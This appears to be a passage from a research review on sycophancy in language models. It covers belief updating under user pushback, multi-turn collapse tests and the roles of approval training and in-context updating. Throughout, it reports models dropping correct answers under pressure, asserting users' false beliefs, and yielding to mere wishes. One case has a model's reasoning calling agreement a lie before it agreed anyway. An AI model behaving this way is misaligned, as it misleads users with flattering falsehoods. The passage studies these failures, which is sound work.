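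But role-play doesn't fully control these opinions. Probine and colleagues reminded their agents of the assigned opinion before every post, and the agents still drifted towards a shared default stance. An ordinary chatbot may also be playing a role, that of a helpful assistant. The objection is therefore mainly that a result from one role may not hold in another. A social media user has little reason to give way to a stranger, whereas developers train an assistant to be useful to the person it is talking to.

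*To Manipulate or Not* (Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil, 2026) came closer to ordinary pushback by giving one of the two debaters no assigned stance. The other debater argued for human causes of climate change, for natural causes or for neither. On a scale where 6 means full support for human causation, GPT-6 Luna without an assigned stance started at 5.91 and moved by no more than 0.11 on average over 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite started at 4.72 and moved 0.63 to 0.93 points towards natural causes. Luna started further from an opponent arguing for natural causes, so its smaller movement could equally reflect discounting by distance or a stronger prior.

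Siahkamari and colleagues also compared each debater's rating with the opinion implied by its replies of accept, reject or ignore. The two matched only about a third of the time and differed by an average of about 1.4 points on the seven-point scale. A model that concedes a point to a user may still give its original opinion if asked directly. For the same reason, the accept and reject replies in Cau and colleagues' simulations may not reliably reflect opinion.

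Using real people as the other party doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people held multi-turn conversations with a model, but the researchers had fixed the model's initial stance.

### A test without assigned opinions

A better experiment would let the model form its own estimate of a quantity it has no default opinion about. For example, the prompt could give four readings from an invented instrument, averaging 500, and a standard deviation of 80 for single readings. Someone with no other information should estimate 500, with a standard deviation of 40. The prompt would not assign the model a persona or mention stubbornness. A user would then object and give a different figure, in the same words every time.

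Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, used an invented policy question for a similar reason and had agents report their opinions from 0 to 100. Their results also show why the user's claim should be a number, because a model may misread the intended distance when the claim is in prose. The researchers tracked each agent's belief outside the language model and used the model to put beliefs into words and read them back. The average belief started at 0.50, but small misreadings accumulated until agents using Llama-4-Scout reached a consensus at 0.01.

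The user's figures could lie 20, 40, 80 and 160 above and below the model's estimate, each in a new conversation. Suppose the prompt says that the user's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 40 and shows a record of earlier claims that fits this. An unbiased model would close half the gap every time, moving by 10, 20, 40 and 80. A model that moved by 10, 18, 25 and 20 would be discounting by distance. Even the furthest claim is less than three standard deviations from what the model should expect, so one such claim gives little reason to doubt the record.

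This scale has no nearby endpoints, so distance would no longer depend on extremity. Repeating the test with readings that average 300 or 2,000 would check whether the starting value matters. The model would reply with a number, so the experimenter could see a shift of 3 or 4 that a seven-point scale would hide. Repeated runs would show the spread of answers as well as their average. In control conversations, the user would ask the model to reconsider without giving a figure, to show how much the estimate moves when no figure is given.

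Two further conditions would test the role-play objection directly. The model could receive the same readings and claims while playing a social media user, once with Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues' instructions about persuasion and resistance and once without. If distant claims lost influence only with those instructions, the curve in their experiment would reflect the instructions. If distant claims lost influence in the role but not for the ordinary assistant, the model would be portraying a human tendency that it doesn't show when a user disputes its own answer.

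## Contrary advice, supporting advice and repeated pushback

The latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues gave the models no persona or assigned opinion, so it is closer to ordinary assistant use than a simulated social network is. A model chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice that supposedly came from another model, and then gave a final answer. The advice contradicted the first answer, agreed with it, or consisted only of "xx". The prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as a figure between 50% and 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points. In half of the conditions the model could see its first answer when it chose again, and in the other half "xx" replaced that answer. Gemma 3 12B, the main model, answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 conditions.

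### Measuring confidence against an ideal observer

A language model calculates a probability for every token it might write next. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the probabilities of "a" and "b" right after the words "My answer is:". They then used 40,000 questions to rescale these probabilities so that, for example, answers given a probability of 80% would be right about 80% of the time.

This method let the researchers record the model's confidence and then hide the answer from it, which is impossible with people because they remember stating their confidence. It also avoids relying on a model's stated confidence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, questions whether such statements are estimates of correctness.

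The ideal observer starts from the model's measured confidence, takes the adviser's stated accuracy at face value and applies Bayes' rule. If a model is 80% sure and the adviser is right 70% of the time, the model's confidence should drop to 63% when the adviser disagrees and rise to 90% when the adviser agrees. The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal, in percentage points.

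| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Supporting | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Contrary | −30.0 | +8.6 |

On the same questions, the same model therefore moved far too much after contrary advice when it couldn't see its earlier answer, and slightly too little when it could. An ordinary chat resembles the second case because the model's earlier reply stays in the conversation.

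### What a visible answer does

When Gemma received no advice, it never changed a visible answer and, judging from the reported averages, changed a hidden one about 12% of the time. A reasoner who has learned nothing new has no reason to switch, so keeping the answer is not an error in itself, and much of the 12% probably comes from the random sampling of replies. The 21-point rise in confidence is an error, because the visible answer was a single letter without any reasoning and gave the model no new information about the city.

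Contrary advice led Gemma to change its answer in 85.0% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was visible. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a term from research on people's tendency to think better of an option because they picked it. They tested three explanations for the effect.

One possible explanation for the bias was that the model copies the answer it sees. To test this, the researchers gave the model a trivial task, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed this planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own, so it was still taking the question into account. The bias was also about as large for invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt, which counts against a second explanation, that text in the prompt outweighs knowledge from training.

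In the third test, the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model, and the effect disappeared. Gemma departed from the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The resistance therefore seems to depend on the answer being the model's own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar result for six open-weight models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

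### Why the results point in opposite directions

When a visible answer raises confidence without new evidence, the effect looks like confirmation bias because the model favours what it has already concluded. Gemma's response to advice does not fit biased interpretation, however, which would make the model overweight supporting evidence and underweight contrary evidence. With the first answer hidden, contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule warrants, and supporting advice 1.095 times as far. If those averages held in the 80% example, contrary advice would lower confidence to about 37% instead of 63%, while supporting advice would raise it to 91% instead of 90%.

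Gemma even responded to advice that was no better than chance. When the adviser was right 50% of the time on a two-option question, Gemma switched about half the time at an initial confidence of 77%. The initial confidence at which it switched half the time rose to 92% when the adviser was right 60% of the time, and to 96% when the adviser was right 70% of the time. An ideal observer would switch only when its confidence was below the adviser's accuracy.

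The gap between 2.58 and 1.095 somewhat exaggerates the asymmetry, because confidence can't rise above 100%. If a model is 80% sure and an adviser who is right 90% of the time agrees with it, its confidence should ideally rise to 97%, and even a rise to 100% would give a ratio of only 1.16. If a model started at 80% and doubled the effect of all advice on its log-odds, it would score about 1.8 for contrary advice and 1.3 for supporting advice, averaged over adviser accuracies from 60% to 100%. The ceiling can therefore produce only part of the gap.

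Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the models showed no confirmation bias under these conditions, but leave open whether it appears under others. One reason is that a visible answer plus supporting advice usually took confidence above 90%, which left no room to measure overweighting. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o showed both effects. OpenAI's o1-preview also tended to keep visible answers, but its probabilities were not accessible. DeepSeek 7B did not follow the advice at all. The journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, keeps the same two mechanisms.

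### Whether one rule could produce both

Discounting by distance does not explain these results. Showing the model its answer left the cities, the two latitudes and the advice unchanged, so the gap between advice and answer was also unchanged. Yet switching fell from 85% when the answer was hidden to 39% when it was visible. A visible answer also raised confidence when there was no advice to discount, which discounting would not explain even if the model has to see its answer to measure distance from it. After subtracting that rise, Kumaran and colleagues found that contrary advice still moved confidence 2.0 times as far as it should.

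Distance might have some smaller effect that the study did not test for. In Gemma's questions, the wrong option differed from the true latitude by half its value, so the gap was 2 degrees for a city at 4 degrees and 30 degrees for a city at 60. Comparing cities with different gaps but the same initial confidence would test for this effect using existing data.

A different single rule comes closer. Write $P$ for the model's initial log-odds in favour of its answer, $w$ for the prior weight and $e$ for the force of the advice in log-odds. The final log-odds are

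$$F=wP\pm e,$$

with a plus for supporting advice and a minus for contrary advice. In the example, $P$ is 1.39, and the final confidences of 91% and 37% are log-odds of 2.35 and −0.55. Both follow from $w=0.65$ and $e=1.45$, where a perfect Bayesian would use 1 and 0.85. A model that overreacts equally to all advice and underweights its earlier opinion can therefore look as if only contradiction affects it, because the two errors add up when the advice is contrary and nearly cancel when it is supporting.

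This calculation uses only two averages, but Kawada and Kellis also measured prior weights below one when a user or tool supplied a claim. With the answer hidden and no advice, Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right on average, so the underweighting of the prior would have to begin when advice arrives. Plotting final against initial log-odds for each kind of advice would help test this rule, which implies two parallel lines. The effect of a visible answer would still need a separate term.

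### What repeated pushback should do

Users often object more than once. Suppose a listener believes a value is 120, and another person keeps insisting it is 180. Under the illustrative rule from the blood-pressure example, the listener closes a fraction $0.5\,e^{-d/20}$ of a gap of size $d$ each time. The table compares this listener with one who always closes 10% of the gap.

| Message | Shift, discounting by distance | Shift, constant 10% |
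|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 15 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

Both listeners reach about 172 after 20 messages, but after ten, the one who discounts has reached only 139, while the other has reached 159. The discounting listener then speeds up because each small concession brings the claim closer, which makes the next message more effective. Under this rule the shift is largest at a gap of 20, so the listener speeds up only if the gap starts out wider than that. If influence only levelled off at long range, as in Baker's log-gamma model, the listener would not speed up at all.

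For yes-or-no answers, the pattern described earlier for two messages continues. Each shift in log-odds equals the previous one multiplied by the prior weight, so discounting again implies growing shifts. Under Bayes' rule, the shifts stay equal only if every message brings independent evidence. A user who only repeats a claim adds very little evidence after the first time, so an ideal reasoner would barely shift again.

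Most experiments record only when the stated answer changes, which is weak evidence about how fast the model's confidence shifts. Suppose a model's log-odds start at 4 and each message lowers them by 0.5. Its answer holds for eight messages and flips on the ninth, which looks sudden although the log-odds fell steadily. Averages over many questions can instead make an accelerating shift look like a slowing one, because the model changes its answer early on the questions where it is easily moved. The share of remaining conversations that flip may then fall over time even if the log-odds fall faster with each message in every conversation.

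### Collapse over 25 turns

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran some of the longest such tests on recent models. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user with a mistaken belief, for example that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. It had to make a new argument every turn and never concede. Another copy of Sonnet 5 scored each of the tested model's replies from 4 (firmly correct) to 0 (collapse, or asserting the false belief without qualification). A person who checked 100 replies agreed with 88% of its verdicts on whether the model had collapsed.

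After 25 turns, the models had collapsed on 65% to 97% of the false factual beliefs, compared with 25% to 51% after five. These figures include the few questions a model got wrong before any pushback. The next table excludes those questions. For each period, it shows the percentage of conversations in which the model collapsed, counting only those where it hadn't collapsed earlier.

| Model | Turns 2–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–25 |
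|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 86% | 43% | 25% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46% | 52% | 38% | 33% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 34% | 21% | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23% | 27% | 15% | 11% | 17% |

Only Gemini clearly became more likely to collapse after the opening turns, and its later figures are based on seven or fewer conversations. The small rises for DeepSeek and GPT reflect the first period having four rounds of pushback instead of five. When the user's belief was an ethnic or other stereotype, collapse was rarer, at 20% to 62% after 25 turns. It again mostly came early, except in GPT-5.6 Terra, which never collapsed in the first five turns.

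These rates don't rule out faster movement within individual conversations. The graded scores are better evidence, because a model gradually approaching the user's view should weaken before it collapses. Tang and colleagues found that falling scores did not reliably predict collapse. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek held the correct position at full strength on turn 9 and collapsed on turn 12.

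The models' opinions also probably hadn't reached the user's claim by then. Tang and colleagues examined the available written reasoning behind the collapses and found that it still contained the correct fact in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and type of question. DeepSeek's reasoning about the traffic lights even described agreement as a lie. Written reasoning doesn't always show what determines a reply, but a rule about opinions can't easily explain a reply that contradicts the opinion expressed just before it.

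The style of the pushback also mattered, although the user's claim never changed. Scores fell after 44.3% of emotional appeals, 20.0% of appeals to faulty logic and 21.6% of plain objections. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have used emotional appeals when a model's position was already weakening. In a more controlled comparison, DeepSeek had collapsed on 50% of the factual questions by turn 5 when the user adapted to its replies, but on only 20% when the objections followed a fixed script.

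More turns of pushback don't always increase sycophancy. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that process images, reports that spreading the pressure over several turns raised sycophantic reasoning on one set of medical images and lowered it on the other datasets. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), which models the number of turns until the first wrong answer, reports that the risk of that error increases as the dialogue goes on. The studies use different questions and kinds of pressure, so the effect of additional turns probably depends on both.

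### Bare challenges and counter-claims

Early work on pushback relied heavily on bare challenges. In the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues found that models often dropped correct answers after a trivial challenge. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) show that this finding is a poor guide to newer models. They asked eleven newer models whether the narrator's action in each of 240 short stories was wrong or acceptable. They then replayed each conversation twice, with and without one line of pushback, to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway.

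"Are you sure?" and two insults changed only about 2 or 3 more answers per 100. "I don't think your answer is right" and a more certain version of it changed 8 or 9 more, and an opinion on the opposite side changed 12 or 13 more. Smaller open models vary more. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that pushback without content changed answers less often than a stated opinion in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, but slightly more often in Llama-3.1-8B (38.6% compared with 32.8%).

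Huang and Zhang also found that the models most affected by one kind of pushback were not the ones most affected by the other. When the user gave an opposing opinion with fair confidence, GPT-5-mini changed 38 more answers in every 100, but it changed only 5 more after "I don't think your answer is right". For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 3 and 15. Across ten models, the average correlation between the rankings for the two kinds of pushback was −0.01. This counts against a general oversensitivity to contradiction, which should make the same models vulnerable to both. The result depends partly on how the experimenter asks for the final answer, since the correlation rose to between 0.34 and 0.65 with yes-or-no questions.

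Initial certainty mattered for both kinds. A fairly confident opposing opinion changed about 40 more answers in every 100 when a model's own answers to the same story had been divided than when they had all agreed. *Who Flips?* (2026) similarly reports that models that hedged more in their first answers were more likely to change them when challenged. As with the adoption rates in arithmetic, Bayes' rule predicts this as well as discounting does.

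### Recovering a correct answer

If pushback only pulled models towards the user, it would rarely repair an answer unless the user happened to be right. A bare challenge repairs some anyway. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on trivia questions. The models turned about 42% of their right answers into wrong ones and repaired about 13% of their wrong ones. By Lee's formula, pushback raises accuracy only if the model's initial accuracy is below

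$$\frac{c}{c+k},$$

where $c$ is the share of wrong answers repaired and $k$ the share of right answers lost. That limit is about 24% for these two models, compared with 76% for Lee's Qwen3-4B when it had room to reason.

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found that the ratio of lost to repaired answers fell with size in two model families and reached one at 7 to 8 billion parameters. It also shows that results can depend on how a lost answer is defined. In one small model, emotional pushback produced fewer switches to a wrong answer than simple pushback did. Including answers that the model dropped without replacing reversed the comparison, though the reversed difference was not statistically significant. No influence function describes a model that drops its answer in this way, moving away from its opinion without moving towards anything else.

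Models seem to recover from wrong answers mainly by working through the problem again. On arithmetic questions in Huang and Zhang's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed calculation in only 15% of its replies without pushback, but in 70% to 91% under most forms of pushback, and it gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any calculation, and after an opposing opinion it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

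Some models change their answer repeatedly over several rounds of pushback. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) tested reasoning models over eight rounds of challenges and classified the results into patterns, including quick recovery, late collapse and oscillation (at least three changes between right and wrong). Claude 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 oscillated unusually often. Under any of Baker's rules, repeated insistence on one answer should move a model steadily towards it, so oscillation needs another explanation. For example, the model may attempt the question afresh each round, or the challenges may dispute whatever it said last.

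### The order of the arguments

The multi-turn studies provide little evidence on primacy and recency. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, the simulated user wrote each message in response to the previous reply, so nobody could replay the same arguments in reverse order. An argument on turn 12 may succeed because it is stronger than the earlier ones, because they made the model more receptive, or because it is the most recent.

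Kawada and Kellis, who did reverse the order of two conflicting messages, found recency in all nine of their models, meaning that the later message had more influence. The choice-supportive bias resembles primacy in that something early in the conversation has a lasting influence, but in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment that influence came from the model's own answer and disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. A model could therefore favor its own first answer and, in the same conversation, still give the user's latest message more weight than the earlier ones. In Rabin and Schrag's model, by contrast, the first piece of evidence creates the lasting bias.

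### The same pushback from different starting answers

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 assistants in five-turn conversations with users who argued for opposite sides of 38 topics, from euthanasia to pension reform. When the user asked for the assistant's opinion, the typical assistant ended on the user's side, whichever side that was, for 50% of topics. When the user argued without asking, the figure was 79%. The assistants' final positions were far apart because the users made opposite arguments, which would separate unbiased listeners too. A direct test of polarisation would instead give the same pushback to copies of a model that start from different answers.

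In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), the two sides did see the same exchange. Ten models took part in 60 three-round policy debates and privately rated their chances of winning after each round. The two sides can't both be likely to win, so high ratings from both reveal overconfidence. However, the models argued assigned positions, and a debater can expect to win without believing its own case.

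Huang and Zhang's experiment comes closest to a direct test. They replayed the same stories with the model committed to either verdict, sometimes using an answer it had given in only a minority of attempts. The user then either opposed or endorsed that verdict in identical wording. For example, a copy committed to "acceptable" and a copy committed to "wrong" could both receive the line "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was wrong."

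In most of the models, the line moved both copies towards the user's verdict. Copies holding the model's usual answer switched more often when the user opposed it, and copies holding the minority answer were less likely to give it up when the user endorsed it. This is the opposite of polarisation, although Huang and Zhang did not design the comparison to test for polarisation and it involves only a single message. When the user opposed their answer, copies gave up the minority answer much more readily than the usual one, which suggests a pull back towards the model's usual answer.

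Planted answers influenced the models' later answers, so this method can create different starting points. On stories where a fresh attempt would have contradicted the planted verdict 79% of the time, the models abandoned it in about 42% of cases without any pushback. Adding a rationale lowered this to about 31%. But when Huang and Zhang planted the model's usual answer, a rationale reduced the effect of an opposing opinion by only 3 percentage points on average. Text that keeps a model consistent without pushback therefore does little to help it resist an opposing opinion.

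A fuller test would plant opposite answers in two copies of a model, give both the same balanced series of messages from sources of known accuracy, and record the log-odds after each message. Each message multiplies the gap between the copies by the prior weight, so the gap stays constant under Bayes' rule, where the weight is 1. After four messages, a gap of 4 would grow to about 11 with a weight of 1.3 and shrink to 0.25 with a weight of 0.5. A control pair that received neutral messages would show how much of the change came from the planted answers losing influence.

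## How much depends on who makes the claim

Gemma defended an answer when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own, but not when the prompt attributed it to another model. Who makes the counter-claim might matter just as much. A user, a stranger and a textbook can all give the latitude as 16.8, which is 8.5 degrees from the model's 25.3 in each case. If models respond very differently to the three, distance alone can't predict the effect of pushback.

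Researchers disagree about why users have so much influence. Some think training on human approval taught models to agree with the person they are talking to. Others think models update too readily on any claim in the conversation, whoever makes it.

### Approval training as the cause

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of replies, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model towards replies that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this process makes a model more sycophantic in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

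In an idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each reply by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Here $r$ is the reply's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the training. If every reply that agrees with the user earns $r_a$ and every reply that corrects the user earns $r_c$, it follows that

$$\log\frac{P(\text{agree})}{P(\text{correct})}=\log\frac{P_0(\text{agree})}{P_0(\text{correct})}+\beta\,(r_a-r_c),$$

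where $P_0$ is the model's probability before this training, with the user's claim already in the prompt.

The last term is a fixed bonus in log-odds that does not depend on distance. With a bonus of 2, a model that would have agreed half the time agrees 88% of the time, a rise of 38 points, and one that would have agreed 1% of the time agrees 7% of the time, a rise of 6 points. An experimenter who only counted changed answers might therefore conclude that the model discounts unlikely claims, even though the bonus does not change the prior weight.

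Distance could still affect the model through the people who compare its replies. A rater may not know whether a village lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees north, but would probably mark down a reply that accepted a latitude of 95, since latitudes stop at 90. The bonus for agreement would then shrink for absurd claims. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia also suggest that raters who share a user's misconception may prefer replies that repeat it, which would especially reward agreement with common errors. A discount learned this way would depend on what the raters knew, not on the model's own opinion.

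There is reasonable evidence that training on human approval rewards agreement, though not always. For prompts in which a user stated or implied something false, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Picking the best-scoring reply from a larger sample made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest. Shapira and colleagues also cite Sharma and colleagues' finding that people tend to prefer replies that match the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness.

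This mechanism amplifies a tendency to agree that the model must already have, and that tendency can be strong. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models of about 7 billion parameters multiple-choice questions, adding a user's belief in a randomly chosen wrong option. The models picked that option 63.7% of the time on average, and each picked it at least 46.6% of the time. Two of the seven, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B, had never had approval training. This suggests, though not decisively, that approval training isn't the whole cause. Small models without such training often do little better than guess on these questions, and may just repeat a letter that appears in the prompt.

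### Too much updating on any claim

Itai Shapira also co-wrote the main statement of the rival explanation, with Cheng and Orgad. They argue that sycophancy is a failure of in-context updating, the generally useful process by which models revise their answers as information enters the conversation. If so, any speaker should be able to change a model's answer, and speakers who seem more reliable should change it more. This explanation makes no prediction about distance by itself, but it implies that any discount for distance should be the same for equally credible speakers.

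Shapira and colleagues tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They took questions a model had answered correctly, added one sentence endorsing a wrong option, and varied only the source of the endorsement. It came from the user, a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook or several independent sources.

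Credible sources moved the models far more often than the user's own belief did, and the user moved them somewhat more often than an uncredentialed third party such as the friend. The models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher accuracy rate (20%, 50% or 90%). They were especially responsive to an answer from a lookup tool they had called themselves, but most moved nearly as much when a user merely reported that the tool had given that answer.

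In another test, the user and an outside source endorsed different wrong options in the same prompt. Models that changed their answer usually sided with the outside source, which looked more trustworthy. The same ranking of sources appeared when the claim came as pushback after the model had answered. However, a model's response to a claim in one format only moderately predicted its response to the same claim in the other, with a correlation of 0.49.

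Shapira and colleagues also tried to remove the user as an audience. They told the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both conditions. To check that the models had processed the instruction, they asked them who would receive the reply and gave them a side task in which the best choice sometimes depended on the recipient.

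This is evidence against the idea that models work out what will please the user and say it. It is much weaker evidence against approval training as the cause, because training could have produced a habit of agreeing that persists without an audience. The prompts in both conditions also told the models that their score depended only on correctness, which may have weakened any tendency to please and so reduced the effect of having an audience.

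### Models that resist everyone

If sycophancy is excessive updating, models that yield less to users should also yield less to better sources. For this comparison, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the model had first answered wrongly and had the user or source endorse the correct option, so half of all the suggestions were right. Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% of those from a credible source. Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%.

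Opus 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5 by the usual measure, but it also rejected most of the suggestions from credible sources, including many that would have corrected a mistake. Sonnet 5 accepted the source's suggestion almost every time. Neither pattern looks like good judgement. Confidence could explain part of the difference, since a model that is more confident in its first answer should be less likely to change it, whoever disagrees.

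Comparing a model with itself avoids that problem. Shapira and colleagues added instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user, such as telling the model not to change its answer just because the user pushes back. The models then adopted fewer of the user's suggestions, but also fewer of the credible source's. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 in the four commercial models and 0.90 in two small open models, where the researchers also altered internal activity directly. With so few models, the exact size of these correlations means little, but the side effect is hard to dismiss.

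### A test at one distance

These results don't show whether distance matters. For the tests in which the four commercial models had begun with the correct answer, Shapira and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B rank the wrong options by plausibility, and always used the most plausible one as the user's claim. If distance is measured by improbability, that claim was about as close to the model's answer as a wrong claim could be. Under a distance rule, the results therefore give only one point on each source's curve.

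Choosing the most tempting error as the claim also makes each claim weaker evidence, just as an answer that a common arithmetic slip would produce is weaker evidence than one that only a rare slip would produce. If a question has ten options and a source is right 90% of the time, its endorsement should add 4.4 to an option's log-odds when its mistakes are spread evenly, but only 2.9 when half of them land on that option. A study of distance would have to account for this difference.

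Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, show how easily the plausibility of a claim can be confused with the support for it. They gave models 20 counterintuitive probability problems in which the user always endorsed a wrong answer. When the user gave only the answer, chosen to match a typical human error, accuracy fell by 11% on average relative to the models' earlier scores. It fell by 7% when the user added a fallacious argument written by the researchers, and by 34% when another language model had produced both the wrong answer and the argument.

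So the support behind a claim matters even when the speaker is the same. But the third condition changed both the arguments and the wrong answers. Machine-written arguments may be more convincing, and one model's errors may already seem plausible to other models. Avena and colleagues did not measure how likely the tested models thought each wrong answer was, so it is unclear how much of the 34% came from the claim being close to what the models already believed.

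### What being the user adds

Atwell and colleagues designed BASIL to separate the effect of an opinion from the added effect of attributing it to the user. Models predicted how a conversation would end, judged whether an action was moral, and judged whether an action would be acceptable in a given country. None of these tasks has certain answers. A model first estimated the probability of an outcome from some evidence. It then gave a new estimate when told that someone with a common first name believed in the outcome, and another when told that the user did.

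The table shows the shift in log-odds caused by the named person's opinion, and the further shift when the opinion became the user's.

| Model | Third party's opinion | Extra for the user |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The two small Llama models responded strongly to the user's opinion but hardly at all to the third party's, as the approval explanation predicts. GPT-4o-mini responded mostly to the opinion itself and only a little more when it came from the user, which fits the updating explanation better. The extra shift for the user was statistically significant in all six models. In total, the user's opinion would move GPT-4o-mini from 50% to about 60%, Haiku to 54% and the smallest Llama to 76%.

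The two columns do not perfectly separate reasonable trust from deference to the user. A user who mentions only a friend's opinion may be hinting at their own, as Atwell and colleagues point out, so the first column could include some deference. The second could include some reasonable trust, since a user may know more about the case than a stranger called Emma. Wang and colleagues also found that, across their seven models, a self-described expert's opinion produced 13.6% more agreement on average when it was given in the first person than in the third. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an authority made almost no difference.

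Atwell and colleagues then compared the models' final probabilities with Bayes' rule. They asked each model for its prior and for the probability of the evidence if the outcome was true and if it was false, then used those answers to calculate what its final probability should have been. Even with no opinion in the prompt, the models were typically off by 20 to 45 percentage points. Adding the user's opinion changed that error by −3 to +6 points. When a model's estimate was too high and the user pushed it higher, the error grew, by 21 points in Llama 3.2 3B. When the estimate was too low, the push usually brought it closer to the calculated probability.

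Much of that last pattern is arithmetic, because raising a number that is already too high makes it less accurate. The benchmark also includes only the evidence, so a model that sensibly treats the user's opinion as a little more evidence will seem wrong. BASIL therefore measures how much the user's identity adds better than it measures how much influence an opinion should have.

Atwell and colleagues also trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama on those of its own answers that best fitted Bayes' rule. The training target was the same whether or not the prompt included someone's opinion. The extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a third party rose from about zero to 0.66, so the model now deferred to third parties almost as much as to the user. This suggests that special deference to the user and general deference to opinions can change separately, at least in one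 very small model.

The strongest evidence against a pure updating explanation comes from Shapira and colleagues' own tests on two small open models. In some prompts the user expressed a wish instead of a belief, such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by one of the answer options. A wish is not evidence about a factual question. Yet Llama-3.1-8B gave way to wishes in 57.7% of cases, about as often as to beliefs or doubts (57.4%). Qwen2.5-7B gave way more often to wishes (73.6%) than to beliefs or doubts (51.3%).

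The models may have read the wish as an instruction. Following it would then be obedience, which is not quite approval-seeking but is not updating either. A mild instruction to avoid being overly agreeable cut the rate at which Llama gave in to wishes from 57.7% to 4.3%, while the rate for beliefs and doubts fell only to 21.8%. Shapira and colleagues did not report this test for the four commercial models, where it would be more informative.

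### Shared and separate mechanisms

To test whether sycophancy and updating depend on the same parts of a model, Shapira and colleagues looked for the weights (learned numbers) that supported sycophancy in the two open models. They collected 512 cases in which each model had yielded to a user, and estimated how much removing each weight would reduce the yielding. They protected the weights that mattered for ordinary questions and instructions, and set 1,000 of the others, out of billions, to zero.

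After this pruning, Llama gave way to pushback in 48.6% of cases, down from 84.7%, and Qwen in 14.8%, down from 38.1%. Removing 1,000 comparable weights at random had almost no effect, and the models' general abilities changed little. But the models also became less responsive to reliable sources, even though the weights were chosen without using any such source. When a reliable source gave Llama the correct answer to a question it had got wrong, the shift in log-odds towards that answer fell from 6.14 to 2.86, and for Qwen it fell from 24.9 to 18.7.

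In Llama, pruning reduced the effect of a user's incorrect suggestion by 35%, but it reduced by only 11% the effect of a user doubting the correct answer without suggesting another. In Qwen, both effects fell by about 40%. The difference in Llama is another reason to treat bare challenges and counter-claims separately.

Shapira and colleagues then selected a new set of 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources. Of these, 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen were also in the sycophancy set. Repeating the sycophancy selection with new examples recovered 85% of the original set in Llama and 70% in Qwen, while a selection based on plain factual recall shared about 1%. The overlap is therefore real, but it is a little less than half of what a repeat recovers. The pruning also had no consistent effect on excessive praise or emotional validation, so even a complete account of these weights would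 explain only one kind of sycophancy.

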